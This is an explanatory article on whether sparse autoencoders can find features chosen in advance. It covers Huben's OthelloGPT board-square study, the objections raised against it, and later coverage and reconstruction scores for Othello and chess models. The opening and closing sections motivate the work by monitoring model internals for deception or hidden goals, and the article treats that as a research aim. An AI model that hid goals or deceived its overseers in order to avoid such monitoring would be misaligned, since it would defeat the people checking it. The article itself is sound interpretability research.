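# Can sparse autoencoders find features chosen in advance, such as those relevant to AI risk?

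## What sparse autoencoders do and what it means to choose a feature in advance

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It breaks that activity into many units, and researchers hope that each will stand for something a person can recognise, such as French text or legal terminology. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by examining their internal parts. The method became popular in 2023, and developers have since applied it to commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Part of the interest comes from AI safety, because if a unit stood for deception or a hidden goal, people could in principle monitor it while the model runs.

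### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for the token, called an activation. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the list has 4,096 entries, so an activation is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

Single entries in such lists are hard to interpret. Even in layers where the individual units (neurons) have a special role, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input or situation that the model represents. The word "feature" has never had a firm definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. They leaned towards defining a feature as whatever a sufficiently large network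 would reliably devote a neuron to, but admitted that this was slightly circular. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) still lists the missing definition among the field's main gaps.

Most work assumes only that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. The classic example comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen".

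A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced it in tiny networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four, and at 90 percent it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

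*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates superposition with three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each representing one feature. If one feature is active with strength 2, the reading along its own arrow is 2 and the reading along each of the others is −1. Setting negative readings to zero leaves 2, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. But if all three features are active with equal strength, the arrows cancel, and the activation is the same as if no feature were active. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

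### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition without knowing the features beforehand. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *x* is the activation and *z* is a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the *b* terms are learned constants. Each column of the decoder matrix is a learned direction, usually of length 1. The decoder multiplies each direction by its entry in *z* and adds the results to give the rebuilt activation, x̂.

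Each unit of the SAE, with its direction and activation, is called a latent, and the full set of directions is called the dictionary. It helps to distinguish latents from features because a latent may not match a feature of the model.

Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

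The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latent activations, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher sets. A higher λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. In the example of the three arrows, an SAE that had learned exactly those arrows would reconstruct the single active feature with zero error and a penalty of 2λ. The loss does not measure what a latent means or whether it is useful.

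Three numbers usually describe a finished SAE. Dictionary size is the count of latents. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for seven Qwen models, has dictionaries of roughly 32,000 to 128,000 latents with an L0 of 50 or 100, so well under one percent of a dictionary is active on any token. Explained variance measures the quality of the reconstruction:

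$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2}$$

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation.

None of these figures shows that a dictionary contains a particular feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained SAEs on them. In the more realistic of their two settings, the SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance, yet three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, almost all of them frequent ones. A dictionary's size is also a poor guide to what it contains. The team behind Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, cautioned that its 30 million latents do not necessarily represent 30 million distinct features,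 since many probably overlap.

Several designs are in common use, and they differ mainly in how they keep *z* sparse. The original ReLU design relies on the penalty above. TopK keeps the *k* largest latents for each token and sets the others to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero when it falls below that threshold. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to rebuild the activation alone, which makes narrow latents less likely to take over cases that a general latent would otherwise cover.

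### Linear probes and detection scores

The older way to find a feature is to choose it first and then look for it in the model's activations. To test whether a model represents "this text is in French", a researcher collects activations, labels each one French or not French, and fits a linear classifier to tell them apart. This classifier is called a linear probe, and its weights define a direction in activation space.

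An SAE is trained on activations alone, without labels. People then inspect its latents and try to work out what they respond to. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026), a study of image generators, calls this the feature-to-concept task and contrasts it with the concept-to-feature task, in which someone starts with a concept and looks for the latents that match it. SAE training has no step for the second task.

Probes have their own weaknesses. Sharkey and colleagues point out that labeling data can take considerable effort, that a probe finds only what somebody was already looking for, and that its success shows only a correlation. The model may not use the direction the probe finds. Linear probes can read many properties of the input even from networks with random weights.

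Researchers judge a probe and a latent with the same scores. Suppose a target feature is present on four tokens out of ten. A latent has activations of 9, 6, 4 and 0 on those four, and 5, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0 on the other six. A threshold turns the latent into a yes-or-no detector that fires on activations above it. At a threshold of 3, it fires on four tokens, three of them correctly. Precision, the share of firings that are correct, is 3/4. Recall, the share of true cases that the latent catches, is also 3/4. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P+R), which is 0.75 here. Lowering the threshold to 0 adds a false alarm, so precision drops to 0.6 and F1 to 0.67.

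AUROC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. In the example, the positive case scores higher in 19 of 24 pairings, which gives an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

F1 can be much lower than AUROC when the target is rare. Suppose the example had the same four positive tokens but a hundred times as many negative ones, in the same mix. AUROC would stay at 0.79. At the threshold of 3, though, the latent would fire on 103 tokens, only three of them positive, so F1 would fall from 0.75 to about 0.06. For something like deception, which may occur in a tiny share of a model's outputs, a detector can have a respectable AUROC and still be unusable.

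### Features named before the search

In March 2024, Robert Huben asked whether SAEs, which can find features that people can interpret, can also find particular features of interest, such as those relevant to reducing AI risk. Huben had co-written *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the papers that made the method popular. That paper ended with the aim of "enumerative safety", a complete list of a model's features that would guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception. The list has to be complete to give this guarantee, because even many thousands of interpretable features are little help if the list omits a dangerous one.

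A target feature is one that researchers name before they look for it. If they list their target features in advance, they can count the ones they fail to find. Someone who browses a dictionary and keeps whatever latents seem interesting can't tell what is missing. Huben's list consisted of the contents of the squares on an Othello board.

The list can also be badly chosen. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) drew up lists of board properties for chess and Othello, and they warn that their measures are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions. A failed search has at least four possible explanations, and only some of them are faults in the SAE.

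The model may lack the feature, either because it never learned the concept or because it handles the task without it. Researchers usually check with a probe on the raw activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but a failure is weaker evidence that the information is missing. Shi and colleagues describe two features that share a single dimension, one pushing its value up and the other pushing it down. A linear readout can recover at most half the variance of either feature, however rare they are, while a readout that uses ReLU becomes nearly perfect as they get rarer.

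The model may also represent the feature in a form no single direction captures. The best-known candidates are days of the week and months of the year, which Engels and colleagues found arranged in circles in two-dimensional slices of activation space. Swapping the contents of such a slice changed the model's answers to simple calendar questions. Researchers still dispute whether the circle is one two-dimensional feature, because a dozen correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into a layer can produce a similar shape. In either case, each SAE latent represents only one direction, so an SAE tends to cover a curve with many latents that each respond to one part of it. A search for a single latent that means "day of the week" will then fail.

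Even when the model has a suitable direction, the dictionary may have no latent for it. Sharkey and colleagues write that, more often than not, no small set of latents encodes the concept someone wants. They suggest several possible reasons, including a dictionary that is too small and training text that is too narrow. The information is not necessarily lost, though. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) tested SAEs on a model that predicts protein structure. For helices, a common shape in proteins, a linear probe reached an F1 of 0.85 and the best single latent reached 0.73. For strands, another common shape, the figures were 0.82 and 0.51. A probe that used all the latents together kept about 97 percent of the original probe's F1. The SAE had preserved the concepts but spread them over many latents, which is of little use to someone who wants to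 monitor just one.

Finally, an SAE may contain a good latent that nobody finds. This is plausible, given tens of thousands of latents per layer and dozens of layers, and there is some direct evidence for it. One benchmark compares methods of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations. SAEs had done poorly on it when researchers chose latents by their automatic text labels. According to Shi and colleagues, when Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised method to choose latents instead, SAEs came close to a standard fine-tuning method but still did worse than prompting. The earlier scores therefore reflected how researchers chose the latents as well as the quality of the latents themselves.

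### Ways to search a dictionary

The most thorough search scores every latent as a classifier. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches each human-annotated attribute to the latent with the highest F1. Karvonen and colleagues also try thresholds from zero to nine tenths of each latent's maximum activation, then average the best F1 scores over all targets, a measure they call coverage. With thousands of candidates, some latents will score well by luck on a small sample, so the best one needs a second test on fresh data. The search also requires labelled examples, which are enough to train a probe, so it is better suited to testing dictionaries than to finding concepts for which no labels exist.

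A researcher who already has a direction, for instance from a probe, can compare it with every direction in the dictionary. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Korznikov and colleagues count a feature as recovered when some latent's similarity to it exceeds 0.8. A latent can have the right direction and still fail to detect the feature, because the encoder determines when the latent fires and the decoder supplies its direction. In synthetic tests by Bal (2026), which Shi and colleagues review, some latents with the right direction never fired when the feature was present. Bal also compared an SAE for the small language model GPT-2 with probe directions for 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a latent with a similarity above 0.5, a lenient cutoff, and one of those seven latents had no causal effect.

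Contrastive search asks for less. The researcher gathers one set of inputs that show the target and another that do not, runs both through the SAE, and ranks latents by how differently they activate. The same comparison works on two versions of a model, such as one before and one after further training. Some versions correct for the overall level of activity. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses this score for latent *j*:

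$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\mu_j(\text{with})}{\sum_i \mu_i(\text{with})} - \frac{\mu_j(\text{without})}{\sum_i \mu_i(\text{without})}$$

where μ is a latent's average activation over a set (the published formula adds a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid division by zero). A latent that accounts for 4 percent of all latent activation on images of horses and 1 percent on other images scores 0.03.

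This comparison can mislead because two sets of inputs rarely differ in only one respect. If most of the dishonest examples mention money, a latent for money will rank high. Baker deals with a version of this problem in image generators by outlining the object in each picture and ignoring the background. The method then searches for the smallest group of top-ranked latents, up to 64, from which a linear classifier can do nearly as well as with the whole dictionary. Using a group allows for targets that no single latent covers.

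Search by text label needs no examples of the target. For each latent, software collects the passages that activate it most strongly, and a language model writes a short description of what they share. A person or a language model can then search the descriptions for "deception" or "refusal". *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a language model to select and rerank latents for a user's query. This method depends on accurate descriptions, but strongly activating examples can suggest a pattern where there is little to find. In a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an earlier language model, annotators saw a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of sentences that most activated a single coordinate of the model's activations. They also saw one in 82 percent of the sets that most activated a random direction, and in 14 percent of the sets of randomly drawn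 sentences.

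## The first test: board squares in OthelloGPT

Huben could count misses only in a model whose features were already known. Models of board games are suitable because a short program can compute what is on every square from the moves so far. Huben chose a small Othello language model that earlier researchers had studied closely.

### Othello and OthelloGPT

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Its discs are black on one side and white on the other, and each game starts with four of them in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. The disc on a square can flip many times during a game, except in the corners, where discs can't be trapped.

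In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on transcripts of Othello games. The model, OthelloGPT, has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. Its tokens are the 60 squares where a player can move. The 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, so the model could learn which moves are legal but nothing about strategy. It received no rules and no picture of the board, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. It had not simply memorised games, because the error rate rose only to 0.02 percent when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

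A person would need to know the contents of the squares to make such predictions. To see whether OthelloGPT represents them, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20 percent of squares wrong at every layer. Probes with an extra nonlinear step got as few as 1.7 percent wrong, so OthelloGPT did contain the information, but apparently not as simple directions.

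The problem was the labels. OthelloGPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the model represents each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move. With the labels "own", "enemy" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6 percent accuracy at the best layer, compared with 75 percent for the colour labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reported nearly the same figures.

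The labels matter so much because a linear probe can only add, and recovering a disc's colour from its ownership requires multiplication. If black is +1 and white is −1, both for the disc and for the player to move, the product of the two numbers is +1 when the disc is the player's own and −1 when it is the opponent's. Multiplying that product by the number for the player to move gives the disc's colour.

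The model also uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues added a probe's direction to the activations to change one square, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the edit, the predictions contained 2.7 errors on average. Flipping a disc this way reduced the average to 0.10, and erasing one reduced it to 0.02.

An Othello board has 64 squares, each with three possible states, which gave researchers 192 target features. They could label every one exactly, and they knew that the model had a usable direction for almost all of them. If an SAE had no latent for "this square holds an enemy disc", it had probably missed a concept that the model had.

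### Nine matches out of 180

Huben ran the search with his four collaborators on the 2023 SAE paper. They did not have Li and colleagues' model at hand, so Huben trained a new one of the same size on 640,000 games. It predicted an illegal move 5 percent of the time. Linear probes on its activations misclassified about 10 percent of squares, compared with 0.5 percent for Hazineh and colleagues.

Huben then measured each probe's AUROC. A probe gives three outputs per square, one for each state, so Huben scored each state by taking its output minus the average of the other two. The AUROC was above 0.9 for 180 of the 192 targets. The other twelve were for the four central squares, which are never empty. Huben therefore used 0.9 as the threshold for latents too, but called the choice semi-arbitrary.

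The SAE had 1,024 latents and used the original ReLU design. Huben trained it on activations from layer 6, the same layer the probes used. It left 17 percent of the variance unexplained, with about 122 latents active at a time (the L0). That is high for a dictionary of this size, but Huben had reason to accept it because every square is always in one of its three states. A dictionary with a latent for each target would therefore have 64 of them active on every move, plus latents for whatever else the model represents.

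Only nine of the 180 targets had a latent that passed the threshold, and all nine were of the form "this square is empty". For occupied squares, the best latent reached 0.86 on a corner and 0.83 elsewhere. Empty squares and corners are the easier targets, because a square is empty if its token has not yet appeared in the game, and a corner disc belongs to whoever played it. For discs on other squares, the model has to track flips, and the SAE had no accurate latent for the owner of any of them.

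Huben repeated the training with ten random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the order of the data. The matches kept appearing in the same places, mostly the corners and the ring of squares around the centre, so chance in a single run is unlikely to explain the gaps. A few corner latents now passed 0.9 for telling own discs from enemy ones, but no others did. Huben suggested that the inner squares are easier because players can use them from the start and they affect many later moves.

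Some latents seemed to detect legal moves, which would make sense in a model trained to predict them. On inspection, several detected empty squares instead. Legal moves always land on empty squares, and an empty square is often a legal move, so a latent that detects empty squares also scores well as a detector of legal moves.

Comparing directions gave a less negative result. For each probe direction, Huben looked for the most similar direction in the dictionary and found that the two were fairly close but did not match. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), a recent study of Li and colleagues' model, reports that two random directions in 512 dimensions have a similarity of about 0.035. Huben argued that a similarity of 0.6 is enough for a nearly perfect classifier, but several latents with high similarity to a probe were poor classifiers.

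One of these latents fired strongly when the five squares from F2 to F6 all held white discs, and more weakly when the five squares beside them did. People can understand this feature, but nobody had put it on the list. No one knows how many others like it the dictionary contained. Othello boards are much harder to read at a glance than passages of English, so Huben could only use programs to test hypotheses one at a time, and left the vast majority of latents unexplained.

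### Was the setup at fault?

Other researchers soon questioned how Huben had trained the SAE. Its encoder and decoder shared one matrix (tied weights), and its decoder had no learned constant. Joseph Bloom, who had also trained SAEs on OthelloGPT, suspected that both choices made the SAE worse. Others asked about different layers.

When Huben tried earlier layers, layer 3 produced as many as 30 matches. Untying the weights added a few more, so Huben corrected the headline figure from 9 to 33 of 180. Only one of the 30 matches was in the middle ring, the 20 squares between the inner ring and the edge of the board, though that ring accounts for 60 of the 180 targets. Untying the weights still left most of those targets unmatched.

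A good reason to prefer the figure from layer 3 is that the model seems to have finished using the board by its last two layers. Hazineh and colleagues edited the model's representation of the board in one layer at a time and checked whether the predicted moves changed. Edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, even though probes there were about as accurate as in other layers. An SAE trained on a late layer may therefore be less likely to devote latents to single squares, and some of the original shortfall probably came from the choice of layer.

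Another commenter thought that the SAE had had too little training and suggested 10 or even 100 times more data. Huben had trained it on 100,000 games four times over, for a total of roughly 21 million activations. Cao and colleagues used 300 million for their SAEs. They compared eight designs with 8,192 latents each. The designs' scores for reconstructing the board, a measure that Karvonen and colleagues introduced alongside coverage, ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. Huben's result therefore can't represent every SAE trained on this game.

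Quaisley's follow-up, *Research Report*, kept Huben's model and amount of data but changed how the SAE enforces sparsity. All the SAEs had untied weights and used layer 3. With the usual penalty, the count was 29, close to Huben's 33. With no sparsity penalty it fell to 1, so sparsity does help to separate the squares. The best result, 45, or a quarter of the targets, came from a "leaky" version of TopK, which shrinks the smaller activations instead of removing them. Ordinary TopK reached 34. Quaisley chose the settings by educated guesses and reported only the best SAE for each method, so small differences between methods mean little.

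Huben's model was also much weaker than the original, with an error rate of 5 percent instead of 0.01 percent, so its features might have been too blurred for an SAE to separate. Huben granted this possibility but pointed out that linear probes could still find the features. Besides, if SAEs worked only on models trained almost to perfection, they might not work on large language models.

There is some evidence that a better model would not have changed much. A group mentored by Neel Nanda trained SAEs with various sizes and penalties on layer 6 of Li and colleagues' own model and reported "extremely similar" results, though it gave no counts. Another researcher working on that model found few latents for single squares in the later layers and more in the middle ones. Late latents tended to represent combinations, such as a few neighbouring squares all being in particular states.

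An earlier student project, *Studying the benefits and limitations of sparse auto-encoders for compositional reasoning tasks*, had also trained SAEs on Li and colleagues' model in late 2023. The students looked at what activated a sample of latents, rather than searching for the squares one by one. They could not make sense of many of these latents, but some seemed to depend on where the next move would be. One activated almost only when that move was in a cluster of squares near the bottom of the board.

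### A study that found every type of feature

A month before Huben's report, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They wrote that SAEs find all the types of features that probes had found in OthelloGPT. They mainly wanted to trace how the model computes its predictions, and they needed interpretable latents as the parts of that computation.

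He and colleagues trained a smaller version of the model, with six layers, activations of 128 numbers and 1.2 million parameters, compared with about 25 million in Huben's. Its accuracy was 99.5 percent, much better than that of Huben's model. Each layer of such a model contains two modules, an attention module and a multilayer perceptron, which compute something and add the result to the activation. He and colleagues trained a separate SAE, with 1,024 latents, on what each module adds, whereas Huben's SAE decomposed the running total.

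The latents included some for an enemy disc on f-1, one of the player's own discs on e-2, an empty square at c-3 and a legal move at b-3. The first layers had many latents for the position of the current move, the middle layers had many for the state of the board, and the final layer had latents for empty squares and legal moves.

But a single latent for a single square is enough to show that a *type* of feature is present. Because He and colleagues did not report how many squares had one, their result is compatible with 33 matches out of 180, or even fewer. They also did not measure how well the latents detect their targets. They interpreted each latent from the 2,048 board positions that activated it most, less than 0.2 percent of the 1.2 million positions. A latent could therefore seem to detect an enemy disc on f-1 reliably and still miss most of the positions that have one.

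Their dictionaries had problems too. About three quarters of the latents were dead, meaning they almost never fired, and in the later layers the L0 sometimes approached 128, the full number of dimensions. He et al. thought they had probably set the sparsity penalty too low. They also noted that Othello needs far more features at once than ordinary text does, because the model has to represent a whole board. Some of their latents covered several squares. One that they traced in detail represented the state of six squares together, which is closer to Huben's row of white discs than to any of the targets.

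### Who picks the ontology?

Bloom's more basic objection was that "you don't get to pick the ontology", meaning the set of concepts into which a model divides its world. Changing the training could not resolve this objection. SAEs are interesting partly because they may reveal concepts that nobody expected. If an SAE doesn't find the concepts a researcher had in mind, the problem may be the researcher's list rather than the SAE.

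Bloom gave two reasons for doubting the list. The first is that a probe's success does not show that the model handles the information in those units, which is a known weakness of probes. The model could spread the board over many overlapping features, or describe it differently, and a linear probe might still succeed. The only latents Bloom firmly expected were ones for "this square is a legal move". The second reason is that a penalty on activations favours latents for combinations, so an SAE might learn "A and B" and "A and not B" even if the model represents A on its own. In that case, small groups of latents should classify squares well where single latents do not. Huben agreed that this was plausible and worth testing.

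The history of OthelloGPT gives Bloom some support. Li and colleagues chose the labels any human player would, black and white, and their linear probes failed because the model used other concepts. Even the corrected labels leave things out. Nanda and colleagues unexpectedly found that the model also has directions for which discs have just flipped, and that changing these directions alters its moves. They also found that, from about the middle of a game, the model often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the whole board right. It probably has shortcuts for crowded boards that don't require knowing every square.

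Hazineh and colleagues found an even clearer case of a model not using a board that probes can read. They trained a single-layer version of OthelloGPT, which made legal moves about 95 percent of the time. Linear probes could read the board from its activations fairly well, but editing the board did not change its moves as expected. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) compares probes and SAEs on OthelloGPT and also favors SAEs, arguing that probes mainly detect whatever is useful for classification, while SAEs better show how features combine.

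Huben accepted that researchers do not get to pick the ontology and said this was part of what made the result interesting. OthelloGPT might have two ontologies at once, one that people understand and one that is alien to them. An SAE could then return plenty of interpretable latents and still miss the ontology that people understand. Huben asked what would happen if the same were true of an artificial general intelligence that people were trying to interpret. Huben meant the report as a counterexample to the inference that if a model contains a human-readable ontology, and SAEs find interpretable features in the model, then SAEs will find that ontology.

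One counterexample is enough to refute a general inference like this if both premises hold in it. The first premise is secure for Li and colleagues' model, because the edits by Nanda and colleagues show that the model uses the squares, whatever else it represents. The evidence for Huben's retrained model is weaker because it comes only from probes. That model made about as many illegal moves as the one-layer model in which the readable board had no causal role. It had eight layers, so it may well have used its board, but an editing experiment would have settled the matter. The replication on the original model therefore matters, but unfortunately the group never published its numbers in the discussion.

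The evidence for the second premise is a few latents that Huben managed to interpret and the record of SAEs on ordinary text. This is probably enough, since nobody in the discussion disputed that SAEs find interpretable features, and the row of white discs is a striking example.

So the evidence supports the narrow conclusion that a dictionary can have many interpretable latents and still lack a given feature, even one that the model has and uses. Huben's original abstract went further and stated that SAEs may fail to find a large majority of the interesting features in a language model. Bloom thought this claimed too much, because nobody understood OthelloGPT well enough to say what an SAE should find there. Huben replied that the stress was on "may" and that this was a single demonstration, then reworded the claim.

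The count of 33 out of 180 is a poor guide to how often SAEs fail elsewhere, partly because Othello boards are a bad fit for them. On every move, exactly 60 of the 180 targets are true, one for each square, but SAEs are built on the assumption that few features are active at once. The squares are also far from independent, because the rules produce long lines of discs of one colour. Quaisley suspects that the model's representation of the board may not divide fully into single squares. Chess might be a fairer test because it allows more arrangements of the pieces.

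In other respects, Othello is an unusually easy test. The labels are exact, and every game in the training data contains thousands of examples of the targets. Ordinary text may contain very few examples of a model that is hiding a goal, and people may disagree about which ones count.

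## Board squares and chess concepts under later measures

Huben counted a square as found only if a single latent could classify it. Bloom's objection suggested a looser standard that counts a square as found if a group of latents can identify it together, even if none of them tracks it alone. Later in 2024, Karvonen and colleagues scored the same SAEs by both standards. Single latents did only moderately well, but groups of latents recovered almost the whole Othello board.

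### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two models, Li and colleagues' original OthelloGPT and a chess model with the same architecture. The dictionaries had 4,096 or 8,192 latents, and training used 300 million tokens, both far more than in Huben's experiment. Each target was a yes-or-no property of the board. The 128 Othello targets were whether each of the 64 squares held an own disc and whether it held an enemy disc. They did not score empty squares, which had supplied all nine of Huben's original matches, so their list was harder than Huben's.

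Coverage, the average of the best F1 scores that single latents reach, has the following formula, where *G* is the list of targets and φ is latent *i* with its threshold at a fraction *t* of its maximum activation:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\ \max_{t}\ \max_{i}\ F_1(\phi_{i,t};\,g)$$

A dictionary scores 1 only if every target has its own perfect latent.

Board reconstruction uses the dictionary as a whole. On 1,000 games, the researchers label each latent with the properties that hold at least 95 percent of the time when it fires. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a property is present whenever any latent with that label fires, and they calculate the F1 score of the resulting board.

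The coverage and reconstruction scores can differ widely. Suppose that D3 holds an enemy disc in ten positions, and that three latents each fire in a different three of those positions and nowhere else. The first fires when D3 and D4 both hold enemy discs, the second when D3 and C3 do, and the third when D3 holds an enemy disc and E3 holds one of the player's own. Each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.3, for an F1 of 0.46, which is the square's contribution to coverage. Together, the three latents identify nine of the ten positions with no false positives, so the F1 for reconstruction is 0.95.

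A square can also score high on coverage but low on reconstruction. A latent that fires in all ten positions and in two others has an F1 of 0.91, but its precision of 0.83 is too low for it to count toward reconstruction. If the dictionary had no other latent for D3, the square would score 0.91 for coverage and 0 for reconstruction.

A high board reconstruction score shows that the SAE has kept the information in pieces that people can read. Someone looking for a chosen feature may still have no single latent to monitor, because the metric doesn't limit the number of latents per square. Like coverage, board reconstruction also needs labels that would be enough to train a probe instead.

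### The board in pieces

These are the best scores that Karvonen and colleagues obtained for pieces on squares:

| | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The first row is a useful control because an SAE with thousands of latents might match some targets by luck, or because those targets depend on simple facts such as the number of moves played. Reconstruction almost fails when the model has learned nothing, so the 0.95 must come from what OthelloGPT learned about the board.

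Bloom's argument predicted the large gap between coverage and reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues attribute it to latents that represent configurations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Huben's latent for a row of white discs also represented a configuration. It would not have added to Huben's tally, but if it was precise enough, it would have helped to reconstruct five squares.

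The SAEs still did worse than probes, especially in chess, so some of the information was missing from the latents or hard to read from them. In chess, the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares because many pieces stay there early in a game, so the position in the transcript is enough to guess where they are. An SAE on the first layer, where the activations contain very little about the board, scored 0.01 for reconstruction under this rule and 0.52 with the starting squares included.

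The usual measures of SAE quality did not show all of these differences. Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well at balancing sparsity against how well the model still predicted moves from the reconstructed activations, but the larger dictionaries did better on coverage and board reconstruction.

### A possible ceiling on Othello coverage

The figure of 0.52 may be too low. Cao and colleagues used the same evaluation suite in 2026 and noted that it divides the Othello total by 192, the number of targets including empty squares. Empty squares don't count toward that total, so even a perfect dictionary would score only 128/192, or 0.667. Cao and colleagues left their own values uncorrected so that readers could compare them with the 2024 results.

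It is less clear whether the ceiling of 0.667 applies to the 2024 table. The paper defines the Othello list as 8 × 8 × 2 properties and divides by the length of the list, which gives no such ceiling, and the probe's coverage of 0.99 is above it. But the probe's score may come from a separate calculation, and the SAE scores do seem to have a ceiling. When Cao and colleagues scored hundreds of SAEs with the suite, the highest coverage was near 0.5, close to the 2024 maximum.

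The control's score is another hint. Averaged over a game, slightly more than half the squares hold a disc, so a typical target is true about a quarter of the time. A latent that fired on every move would have perfect recall and a precision of about 0.27, so its F1 would be roughly 0.4. Dividing by 192 instead of 128 would lower that to 0.27, which is what the SAE on the random model scored. This is only suggestive, because that SAE may have had no latent that fired so often.

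The ceiling probably applies to the SAE rows. If so, correcting for it raises coverage from 0.52 to 0.78 for the trained model and from 0.27 to about 0.4 for the control. Single latents would track discs considerably better than the published table shows, though still much worse than the probe. The chess scores would hardly change. An empty square is one of thirteen possible states in chess, so the same mistake would put the ceiling at 0.92. Correcting for it would raise coverage from 0.48 to 0.52, and the gap between single latents and groups would remain.

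### Checks, pins and forks

The chess model learned from 16 million human games and makes legal moves 99.8 percent of the time. Chess also has concepts that involve several pieces, and Karvonen and colleagues wrote programs to label some of them. En passant is a pawn capture that is available for only one move. A fork is an attack on two valuable pieces at once, and a pinned piece cannot move without exposing its king. The last column below shows the coverage score for SAEs trained on a chess model with random weights.

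| Concept | Linear probe (F1) | Reconstruction | Coverage | Coverage, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant is available | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

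The most impressive result for SAEs is on en passant. One latent detects when it is available almost as well as a probe does, even though this is rare and the model has to combine the opponent's last move with the position of a neighbouring pawn. So a rare target can still get its own latent. The perfect score for check is less impressive because the transcripts mark every check with a plus sign.

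The queen results show why the untrained-model control matters. An SAE on the trained model reached a coverage of 0.96, but one on an untrained model reached 0.93. Queens tend to leave the board as a game goes on, so a latent that tracks the length of the transcript can do nearly as well as one that tracks the queen.

"Player to move can give check" is the clearest miss. The linear probe scores 0.93 on the trained model and 0.19 on the random one, so the trained model has learned the concept and represents it linearly. But the best latent scores only 0.54, barely above the random model's 0.52. A latent that was always on would also score 0.52 if the player to move could give check in 35 percent of positions. The reconstruction score is only 0.27, so the dictionary doesn't seem to have divided the concept among many precise latents either.

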